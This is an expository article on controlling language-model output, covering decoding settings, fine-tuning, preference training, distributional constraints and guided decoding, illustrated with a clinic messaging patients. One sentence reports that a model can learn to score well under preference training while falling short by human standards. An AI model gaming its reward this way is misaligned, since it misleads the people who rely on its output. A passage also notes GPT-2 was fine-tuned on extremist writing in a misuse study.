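# Controllable, interpretable and socially aware text generation as goals for deploying large language models

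## How language models write, and what deployment asks of the text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text that came before. Companies, schools and hospitals build these programs into products that write to people. Whoever runs such a product cares about three properties. Controllability is the degree to which someone can reliably set features of the text, such as its tone or reading level. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out what in the model produced the text. Social awareness is the system's capacity to take account of who is writing to whom, in what setting, and how the words may affect the reader. None of these properties is guaranteed by default, in large part because of how models generate text.

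### One token at a time

The unit of writing is the token, a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given". The product shrinks quickly as the message gets longer. Even if the model gave every token in a 60-token message a probability of 0.9, it would produce that exact message fewer than twice in a thousand attempts, which is why it can word its answer to the same request differently each time.

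The formula has no term for warmth, truth or the reader. Warmth and truth are properties of the whole message, but the program chooses the message one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer (the chain of thought), which can include a draft, but they choose those tokens in the same way.

Decoding is the procedure that turns the probabilities into text. Suppose a clinic's message so far reads "Your operation has been", and only four words can come next. The table gives invented figures for each word's percentage chance of being selected under five decoding settings.

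| Next word | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k = 2 | Top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved | 50 | 68.5 | 37.9 | 62.5 | 52.6 |
| postponed | 30 | 24.7 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 31.6 |
| delayed | 15 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 0 | 15.8 |
| cancelled | 5 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain sampling draws a token according to the model's own probabilities. Temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2, cautions that output becomes deterministic and repetitive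 as the temperature approaches zero.

In a thousand messages from the clinic, the word "cancelled" would appear about 50 times with plain sampling, about 7 times at temperature 0.5 and about 120 times at temperature 2. But none of the settings in the table uses the clinic's appointment records. If the clinic had cancelled the operation and the model still gave "cancelled" a probability of 5 per cent, top-k and top-p would exclude the correct word.

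### Changing the probabilities

The probabilities come from training. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), this kind of large-scale pre-training has gradually become the standard approach to language processing since 2018. Pre-training alone produces fluent text but doesn't fit it to a purpose, and there are three common ways to make it more suitable.

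Prompting is the control method that takes the least effort. A prompt is the text that precedes the output. It can include a standing instruction from the organisation running the product, the user's question and a few sample messages to imitate. Prompting changes only what is to the right of the bar in the formula, not the model's parameters. Solaiman and colleagues described an early version, "context forcing", in which a long opening text primes GPT-2 to continue in the same style and on the same topic. As *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) points out, it is easy to ask for a broad attribute in a prompt, such as warmth, but natural language is too ambiguous to specify how much of it the text should have.

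Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as a clinic's best letters from past years. This changes the model's parameters, and the effect can be strong. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, whose work Solaiman and colleagues report, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing to see how terrorists might misuse it. They had no direct score for ideology, so they used two rough proxies, each model's characteristic terms and how cleanly its output separated by topic. By these measures, the tuned models could produce text consistent with the ideology they were trained on. A clinic could use the same method to get a consistent house style.

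Preference training works from people's judgements instead of sample texts. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer has the model write two answers, $A$ and $B$, to the same request and asks a person which is better. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. A common choice is to fit the scores so that

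$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The developer next adjusts the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Newer variants train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

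This step gives a chat assistant much of its helpful and polite manner, but it also builds in whatever the raters favoured. In *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) note that raters from different cultural backgrounds bring implicit biases, that a single reward model may struggle to represent the values of a diverse society, and that a model can learn to score well while falling short by human standards. When a clinic uses such an assistant, its patients get a manner based on what other people preferred for general readers, in response to other requests.

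### Activations

A language model turns text into next-token probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result up. The model computes the probabilities from the top layer's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token at each, so a 60-token message produces nearly eight million unlabeled numbers.

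People can read a model's activations to look for traces of what produced an output. Solaiman and colleagues (2019) listed this among the uses of language models, as a way to study a model's knowledge and biases. People can also change the activations while the model writes, which is called activation steering. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat steering by prompt and steering by activation as two methods for the same task. A prompt is placed before the input, whereas an activation method changes values in the model's intermediate layers.

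### One message, and the people around it

The developer trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into a product and is responsible for what it writes, and the user talks to it. The text is often about someone else, who may never see it.

A deployer that rents a model over the internet can write the prompt, often set the temperature, and sometimes pay for fine-tuning, but it usually cannot see the activations. To see them, it needs a model whose parameters the developer has published, and the staff to run it. Xu and colleagues used three such models, of seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Findings about activations tend to come from models like these, and a deployer that rents a much larger model cannot assume they apply to it.

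Take a clinic whose assistant writes messages to patients. The clinic is the deployer. A patient expects a knee replacement on Thursday. On Tuesday the surgeon falls ill, the clinic moves the operation by two weeks, and the assistant has to tell her. She can write back, so she is the user, and the message is about her. It is also about the surgeon, who may not want his illness mentioned. Suppose the assistant sends this:

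> We regret to inform you that your elective arthroplasty has been deferred. Should this cause any inconvenience, you may wish to contact the department.

Nothing in it is false, but she may not know the word "arthroplasty", it doesn't give the new date, and its tone is distant on a day when she has probably already arranged for someone to drive her home.

Controllability here means that the clinic can choose how plain the wording and how warm the tone should be, and that every message follows those choices and still includes the new date. Interpretability means that the clinic can find out what in the model produced a message like this one. Social awareness means that the message suits the patient, the news and the relationship between a clinic and someone waiting for surgery.

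A clear instruction may not be enough to control even a simple attribute of a model's text. *GenCtrl* (2026) asked three models of three to four billion parameters for stories at a stated level of formality, then gave them feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable within those turns. With five examples, two did, but strong overshoots still occurred, even though the feedback included both the formality requested and the formality produced. Larger models did better in the same study, so these results are weak evidence of how often control fails in the best current systems.

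*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gave people and models the same social situations and compared their open-ended replies. The models relied too heavily on politeness that minimises imposition, such as "you may wish to contact", even in contexts where people preferred to build rapport. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider reading of the literature, finding that models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but do not apply its norms robustly across cultures. A clinic that asks a model for a polite message may therefore get one that is polite but cold.

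Asking the assistant why it wrote the bad message may not reveal the actual cause. The assistant produces its answer the same way it produced the message, by generating a likely continuation of the text so far. The answer will probably sound sensible, but the clinic cannot tell from reading it whether it matches what happened inside the model.

### Where the three goals come from

Research on each of these goals developed largely separately. The GPT-2 report is a useful early example because it touches on all three, in different places. Solaiman and colleagues named "more controllable text generation" as one of four trends to watch. Their examples included CTRL, a Salesforce model that takes short codes to select a style such as a news story or a review, and GROVER, which writes an article to match a title and author entered by the user. They gave bias its own section and mentioned the study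 of activations in one line of a list of uses. They also touched on the clinic's situation. Someone had built a medical question-answering system on GPT-2, and they stressed in a footnote that its author meant it only as a proof of concept, since understanding a model's biases is especially important in medicine. They did not argue that the goals depend on one another.

In *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness*, Peng (2022) connected controllable generation with fairness, which is one part of social awareness. Peng argued that models learn the surface patterns of text but miss background knowledge such as social norms. As a result, long texts are incoherent, and models can repeat and even amplify the social biases in their training data. Peng proposed better control as the remedy for both problems. Yang, Hovy and colleagues (2024) later set out social awareness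 as a goal in its own right in *Socially Aware Language Technologies*.

Ji and colleagues come closer to a single programme, giving alignment four joint objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. These resemble the three goals in name but overlap less in meaning. They use "controllability" to mean human oversight of the system, including the power to correct it or shut it down. A clinic could have that oversight and still be unable to get a letter written at the right reading level.

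*Statistical Methods toward Trustworthy AI* (Fisher, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, has the outline that most closely matches these goals, with parts on diagnosis, control and societal impact. For diagnosis, Fisher studies influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. This method traces behaviour to the training data, whereas much other interpretability work looks at activations. The part on control deals mostly with rewriting a text so that nobody can recognise its author. The part on impact includes experiments in which conversations with politically biased models influenced people's opinions and their choices about a public budget. Fisher published the six research chapters as separate papers at five conferences.

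The three goals therefore come from separate research lines, and no established programme combines them in exactly this form. They overlap only in narrow areas. *Conversations* (2025) and *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) both look for the activations behind traits such as empathy and then use them to change how a model talks, which involves control, interpretability and social behaviour in one experiment. This technique applies to particular traits, so the more general case for pursuing all three goals together needs a separate argument.

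## What it means for generated text to be controllable

Making that argument requires an exact meaning for each goal, and controllability is the easiest of them to write down. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, take the product formula for ordinary generation and add a condition $C$, which stands for whatever someone wants to be true of the text:

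$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid C)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},C)$$

Control in this sense means drawing texts from $P(\text{text}\mid C)$ instead of $P(\text{text})$. Liang and colleagues also require the text to remain fluent, helpful and varied. Their example of a failure is gardening advice that stays on topic but reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow."

### How a condition changes the probabilities

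*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to split each factor of the product in two. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the text so far,

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},C)=P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\times\frac{P(C\mid x_t,x_{<t})}{P(C\mid x_{<t})}$$

The first part is the model's ordinary probability for the next token. The fraction is the chance that the finished text will satisfy the condition if the program picks this token, divided by the chance before it picks one.

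In the clinic's unfinished sentence, "Your operation has been", the next word is "moved" with a probability of 50 per cent, "postponed" with 30, "delayed" with 15 and "cancelled" with 5. Suppose the condition is that a ten-year-old could read the message, and that 40 per cent of messages continuing with "moved" would meet it, compared with 20 per cent of those continuing with any of the other words. Before the next word is picked, the chance that the message will meet the condition is then 30 per cent. For "moved" the fraction is 0.4/0.3, which raises the word's probability to about 67 per cent, while the other three fall to 20, 10 and about 3 per cent. In practice nobody can compute the fraction exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible way of finishing the message, so control methods have to approximate it, explicitly or implicitly.

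Conditioning also changes the model as little as it can. With a yes-or-no condition, it drops the texts that fail and scales up all the others by the same factor, so a message that was twice as likely as another stays twice as likely. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, show that of all the distributions that always satisfy such a condition, this one is closest to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

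$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p)=\sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p$ is the original model and $p^*$ the controlled one. It is zero when the two are identical.

If the output did not have to stay close to the original model's, control would be trivial, since a program could print one suitable sentence forever. Khalifa and colleagues saw something like this when they trained GPT-2 in several ways to write "very positive" text, as judged by a classifier. One comparison method, which rewarded only the highest-scoring text, produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples: "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Another method, which penalized drifting from the original model, still produced that sentence 4,418 times.

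However, staying close to the original model makes that model the standard of quality, so any faults the condition doesn't address remain. If the clinic's assistant writes coldly and the clinic controls only the reading level, patients will get messages that are easy to read but still cold.

### What the definition leaves out

Controllability overlaps with following instructions, but an instruction is only one way to impose a condition. A deployer can also fine-tune the model or steer its activations. Instructions from different people can also conflict. If a clinic has set a sober tone and a patient asks for pirate slang, a model that uses the slang follows the patient's instruction but fails to meet the clinic's condition. Some conditions are never stated. Liang and colleagues call this implicit control and give the example of a customer service system that must keep a positive tone without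 being asked to.

Control does not imply good values. The Middlebury researchers made extremist versions of GPT-2 that were well controlled by the researchers' rough measures. Liang and colleagues remark that no absolute standard makes positive text better than neutral text, and that which is better depends on the application. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) concerns a different kind of control, requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

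### Content and attributes, rules and degrees

Liang and colleagues divide control into two types. Content control covers format, length, and words that must or must not appear. Attribute control covers more abstract properties such as safety, sentiment, style and topic. They also call these hard and soft control, but conditions of either type can be yes-or-no or a matter of degree. "The message contains the new date" is a yes-or-no content condition that a few lines of code can check. "About 60 words" is also a content condition, but it can be met more or less closely, since 63 words is a near miss and 200 is not. Among attributes, formality comes in degrees, while a deployer may well turn freedom from insults into a yes-or-no rule by choosing a cut-off on a classifier's score.

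Success is measured differently for hard and graded conditions. For a hard condition, it is the share of messages that pass. A graded condition needs a scale, a way of scoring texts on it, and a tolerance. Suppose the clinic asks for a formality of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gets 0.45. Whether control has failed depends on how much error the clinic accepts and whether its scores match patients' sense of what sounds formal. Conditions also vary in detail, from a general request for warmth to the specific phrases that should convey it.

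### Conditions on many texts

Some conditions cannot apply to one text at all. Suppose a model writes biographies of scientists, 20 per cent of them about women, and a publisher wants 50 per cent. No single biography can meet or break this condition. It concerns the average, over everything the model writes, of a feature $\varphi(x)$ that equals 1 if biography $x$ is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. Khalifa and colleagues call this a distributional constraint, as opposed to a pointwise one, which every text must satisfy. They show that the closest distribution to the original that has the right average is a "tilted" version of it:

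$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda\varphi(x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how far to tilt the distribution. Biographies of men keep their total weight of 0.8, because $e^{0}=1$, while the total weight for biographies of women, 0.2, is multiplied by $e^{\lambda}$. The two totals are equal when $e^{\lambda}=4$, so $\lambda$ is about 1.39. The weights now add up to 1.6, and dividing by that makes each biography of a woman 2.5 times as likely as before and each biography of a man 0.625 times as likely. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The condition holds only on average, so a batch of 100 biographies could easily include 45 about women without violating it.

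As the target approaches 100 per cent, $\lambda$ goes to infinity and men disappear from the generated texts. A condition on every text is therefore the extreme case of a condition on the average, and it changes the model more. In the example, reaching half requires a KL divergence of 0.22, and reaching all requires 1.61. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) point out that forcing a feature on every output would only replace one bias with another.

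The clinic may also want its messages to be equally warm, on average, to patients of different backgrounds. A single cold message wouldn't show whether the clinic had met this condition, and thousands of messages could violate it even if each were acceptable on its own.

Khalifa and colleagues were early to combine both kinds of condition in one framework. The tilt scores a finished text, but a language model has to write token by token, so they trained a new model to imitate the tilted distribution. Their GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, wrote about women 7.4 per cent of the time. An exact tilt of $e^{\lambda}=12.5$ would raise this to half, but the trained model reached only about 36 per cent. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, 74.7 per cent were, and 28.8 per cent were about women. Elsahar and colleagues suggested that meeting the condition and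 staying near the original model may conflict.

Later work pursued the same aim with different training methods. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) compared several measures of distance from the target on a similar task, in which every text had to concern science and half had to contain more female than male pronouns. The KL divergence with its two distributions swapped gave the best match, but apparently made the text less varied. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, start from the same tilt and handle hundreds of conditions at once, in models of up to nine billion parameters. Of the two training methods they tried in simulations, the one that first estimates $\lambda$ became unusable beyond about 30 conditions, while the one that penalises missing the target worked with up to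 a thousand.

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, a program sorts them into categories, and in the simplest version each answer's reward is its category's target share minus its actual share. If the target is a fifth for each of five languages and 8 of 16 answers are in English, every English answer scores $0.2-0.5=-0.3$. A language the model never samples cannot earn a reward, so the researchers first fine-tuned the model until all five appeared. Without a target, rewarding only correct answers pushed the model towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and towards Spanish on another.

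Their method also lets a developer set how much weight correctness gets relative to matching the stated mix of answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found no such controlled trade-off in the earlier methods it reviews. Matching a stated mix also requires more than variety. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) distinguishes covering the valid answers to a prompt from matching a target for how often each should appear.

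Language models are poor at matching percentages stated in the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked six models for 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, one per call, and specified that 49.5 per cent of the people should be men. GPT-4o described men 75.0 per cent of the time and Llama-4-Scout 2.8 per cent. Llama-3.3 made 96 per cent of the coats green, although the prompt asked for an even spread over seven colours. Part of the problem is that a model called separately for each text has no record of the earlier ones to balance against. But models also did badly when they produced everything in a single reply. In a related test, 11 models, including the more recent GPT-5.2, wrote 1,000 random numbers this way, and the median model matched only 7 per cent of the 15 distributions requested.

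Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications needing statistical guarantees need outside tools. For the biographies, a program can easily do this by requesting a woman or a man at random with equal probability, which turns a condition on the whole collection into an ordinary condition on each text. This approach helps less with equal warmth across groups of patients, because the imbalance lies in how the model writes and nobody can assign it in advance.

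*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning matches requested shares for gender, race and sentiment more closely than prompting does. Qwen2.5-7B had an average error of 0.267 with an ordinary prompt, 0.311 with a more explicit one, and 0.085 after fine-tuning towards the target. The gender targets were either an even split or the real-world share, which is 21 per cent for women among software developers in the United States. The method can be used with either target but doesn't determine which is right.

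### Whether a model can reach the target

All of this assumes that some setting of the controls would produce the desired text. *GenCtrl* tests that assumption with ideas from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as robots. It treats a conversation as a system that someone steers by typing. The reachable set contains every outcome that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given opening. The controllable set contains only the outcomes that can be reached from every opening or, in practice, from a large share of them, such as 90 per cent.

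Nobody can try every input, so the method samples them and attaches a guarantee. It first divides the scale into $N$ bins, for instance ten levels of formality. If a bin comes up with probability $p$ in each sampled conversation, the chance of missing it $m$ times in a row is $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of the $N$ bins is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that below a small number $\delta$ gives, together with a minimum of $N$ samples,

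$$m\ge\max\left(N,\frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bins and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. If none of them lands in a given bin, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the inputs produce that level less than one time in twenty. A second theorem gives the number of openings to try. The chance of error grows with the number of openings, so each opening needs a stricter test. With similar error limits and the 90 per cent rule, the full test takes more than twelve thousand conversations. The guarantee doesn't require knowledge of the model's internals, which suits a deployer that rents its model.

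In the formality test, Mistral-7B generated the openings, and the requested formality levels were chosen at random between 0 and 1. A classifier scored the results, and errors of up to 0.1 were accepted. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable only with five examples in the prompt, and SmolLM3-3B was not fully controllable even then. Without examples, all three models tended to write too formally.

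"Fully controllable" means that some input leads to each level, even if a request for 0.3 regularly produces 0.6. *GenCtrl* therefore also reports the gap between the requested level and the level of the output. For Qwen3-4B with five examples, the median gap was 0.09, just inside the tolerance. In a separate comparison of model sizes without examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was still off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. A clinic would care more about this gap than about full controllability, because its staff will type the level they want and expect to get it.

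Controllability also depends heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfect at producing an even or an odd number on request. The guarantee covers only the inputs, openings and scorer used in the test, so a clinic that rewrites its prompt has to run the test again.

### Two attributes at once

The clinic wants messages that are both plain and warm. With tilting, a second attribute adds only a second term in the exponent, $e^{\lambda_1\varphi_1(x)+\lambda_2\varphi_2(x)}$, but $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ have to be found together because changing one attribute can shift the other. Controlling two attributes at once is harder when people steer a model by prompt.

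Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested three models of 11 to 14 billion parameters on arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 cases per task. They asked for an attribute at each of five levels, from 0 to 4, both alone and alongside a second attribute. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel any preference for position. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the judged order matches the requested order and around 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives the story results. The first number in each cell is for the attribute alone, and the second is for the same attribute when the prompt also sets the second attribute at a random level.

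| Attribute (partner) | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.58 | 0.97 → 0.70 | 0.93 → 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 0.92 |

Llama-11B still fell to 0.36 when persuasiveness was held at one level and only humour varied, so a varying partner isn't the only cause. Scores stayed much higher for the third pair, formality and assertiveness, with Gemma-12B and Qwen-14B at 0.89 or above in stories. The interference therefore depends heavily on the model and the pair. The paper's title overstates the interference for Qwen-14B, which could be funny and persuasive together nearly as reliably as it could be either alone.

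One possible mechanism is that attributes are correlated in the training data. Liang and colleagues describe a model trained on data where positive sentiment appears mostly in texts about science and negative sentiment mostly in texts about finance. Requesting a positive tone may then also shift the topic towards science. Labroo and colleagues did not test for this. Part of the loss could also come from the attributes themselves, since polite hedging tends to make a sentence longer and less direct.

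The scores probably overstate the models' control, because rank correlation measures only whether the texts are in the right order. Five texts that barely differ can score a perfect 1, so a clinic that needs a particular reading level would want a stricter test. Even on this lenient measure, clarity was the weakest attribute in the study. In arguments, Llama-11B had no control over clarity, with a correlation of −0.02 before politeness was added to the prompt.

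## How generation is controlled, and which methods work best

The most direct way to control a text is rejection sampling, in which a program has the model write drafts and discards them until one meets the condition $C$. This draws from exactly $P(\text{text}\mid C)$. If 30 per cent of drafts pass, it needs an average of about 3.3 drafts per message, but it is nearly useless for conditions that drafts rarely meet. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, and it never produced a second line that scanned, rhymed and ended a sentence. The other methods try to make suitable drafts more common by changing the model's parameters, its next-token probabilities, its prompt or its activations.

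### Training on labelled text

*CTRL* (2019) was pre-trained with a control code, a short label for the kind of text, in front of every training text, so it learned $P(x\mid c)$ from the start. According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters and around 50 codes.

CTRL can use only the codes it was trained with. *Plug and Play Language Models* set out to compare its own method with CTRL on seven topics, but found no CTRL code for two of them, space and the military. A code also stands for a source of text as much as for an attribute. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) trained a similar model on film reviews labelled positive or negative. The model controlled the tone of film reviews well, but when given the opening of a book chapter, it tended to turn the chapter into a film review.

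Developers still use labels, but now add them by fine-tuning an existing model. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models*, did this with seven open models. They put a label, such as one of the six levels of English from A1 (beginner) to C2, before and after each training sentence, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. During a conversation, a program picks the label for the next reply. For English level, it picks the highest the user has shown so far. They describe this rule as a simple demonstration. A clinic would need a different one, because a patient who once wrote an elaborate sentence would get elaborate messages from then on.

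The fine-tuned models followed the labels better than the untuned ones. However, Gendron and colleagues used the same rules to label the training sentences and to grade the output. These rules assign a level using six measures, such as average word length, and they agreed with expert labels only 66 per cent of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that the models learned the rules than that they learned the levels.

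### Preference training

In preference training, the developer is looking for the model $\pi$ that maximises the reward $r(x)$, less a penalty for distance from the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much distance costs. This problem has an exact solution, which *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) prints in full:

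$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to be maximised equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the second lowers the total unless $\pi=\pi^*$, so no other model does better. The solution is the same kind of tilt that evened out the biographies, with the reward in place of the feature $\varphi$ and $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$.

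A small $\beta$ therefore means strong control. Suppose one answer's reward is two points higher than another's. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of their probabilities is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was in the original model. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), one of the variants that need no separate reward model, uses the solution in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. When a rater compares two answers to the same request, $Z$ is the same for both and cancels, so that

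$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The developer substitutes the model being trained for $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until this formula fits the raters' choices. The exact solution is the target of training, but a training run may fall short of it, as Khalifa and colleagues' biographies did.

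### One step of guided decoding

Guided decoding changes the next-token probabilities as the model generates text, without changing its parameters. Suppose a clinic's message to a patient with a knee replacement begins "We are", and only three words can come next. For each word, a classifier estimates the chance that the finished message will be warm, and these estimates are used to adjust the words' probabilities.

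| Next word | Model's probability | Score for "warm" | Reweighted, strength 1 | Reweighted, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writing | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| sorry | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| obliged | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

At strength 1, the program multiplies each probability by its score, which gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.04, and divides by the total, 0.48. "Sorry" overtakes "writing". At strength 2, it squares the scores first. For any strength $s$, the rule is

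$$P_s(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(\text{warm}\mid x_{\le t})^{s}$$

A control strength of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues used higher strengths for stronger control. Yang and Klein noted that the strength would be easy to adjust but left it at 1, because no other value gives the conditional probability.

Preference training has the same form over whole texts. Take $r(x)=\log P(\text{warm}\mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/s$. Then $e^{r(x)/\beta}=P(\text{warm}\mid x)^{s}$, and the best model is

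$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,P(\text{warm}\mid x)^{s}$$

With accurate scores and $s=1$, the two methods target the same distribution. Multiplying the steps of guided decoding together cancels the total at each step against the score from the step before, leaving $P(\text{warm}\mid x)/P(\text{warm})$.

At strengths other than 1, the whole-text formula and guided decoding give different results. Suppose every finished message is either clearly warm or clearly not, so that $P(\text{warm}\mid x)$ is always 1 or 0. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the whole-text formula gives the same distribution at strength 2 as at strength 1, and "sorry" keeps its probability of 0.50. Guided decoding raises it to 0.69, because it squares the probability that an unfinished message will end up warm. A clinic that turns up the strength of a guided decoder to get warmer messages therefore also makes the program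 less likely to choose openings that could still have led to a warm message.

A preference-trained model writes at its normal speed, but training fixes how strongly its output is controlled. Guided decoding takes extra computation at every token, but it lets a clinic adjust that strength from one message to the next.

### Where the scores come from

Guided decoding depends on accurately estimating how the text will turn out. Yang and Klein trained a small classifier on unfinished texts, each labelled with whether the complete text met the condition. The classifier scores the 200 most likely next tokens by whether the finished text is likely to meet the condition, so the method can favour words that lead to a suitable word later. When the topic was space, it produced the phrase "mysterious ship", which led easily to "Earth". "Earth" was on its list of space words, but "ship" was not. On the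 couplets it succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 per cent of the time, which mostly reflects the limits of the checker.

Yang and Klein impose several conditions at once by adding the logarithms of the scores. This assumes that the conditions are independent given the text so far, which may be reasonable for metre and rhyme. It looks riskier for clarity and politeness, which interfered with each other when Labroo and colleagues asked for both.

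Krause and colleagues computed their scores from two predictions instead of using a classifier. One small model predicts the text as if it were warm, and the other as if it were cold. If the first gives the message so far plus "sorry" a probability of 0.02, the second gives it 0.005, and both kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a score of $0.02/(0.02+0.005)=0.8$. In practice, they also adjust for the length of the text. Scoring the entire vocabulary takes two runs, while an ordinary classifier would need one for every candidate token. The comparison also cancels out what the two predictions have in common. For example, a model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability whether the review is good or bad.

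*DExperts* (2021) works in a similar way, with one model fine-tuned on text that has the attribute and another on text that lacks it. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* showed that several such methods are cases of one formula. Given predictions $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ with weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, it finds the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences from them:

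$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\log Q_i(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\right)$$

Giving the original model $P_0$ a weight of 1, a model with the desired attribute $P_+$ a weight of $\alpha$, and a model without it $P_-$ a weight of $-\alpha$ produces $P_0\,(P_+/P_-)^{\alpha}$, the DExperts scheme. The predictions can also come from one model under different prompts, which requires no training. Doubling the weight of Llama-2's predictions under a formal prompt and subtracting its predictions without a prompt made its output more formal than the formal prompt alone did, and its answer about pandas included the Latin name.

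Over 1,000 tasks, the measured strength of most attributes rose smoothly and almost linearly as their weight increased. The method also reduced toxicity in replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the forum 4chan. Llama-2-13B's average toxicity score was 0.288 without control, 0.234 with a classifier in the style of *FUDGE*, and 0.162 with the best formula.

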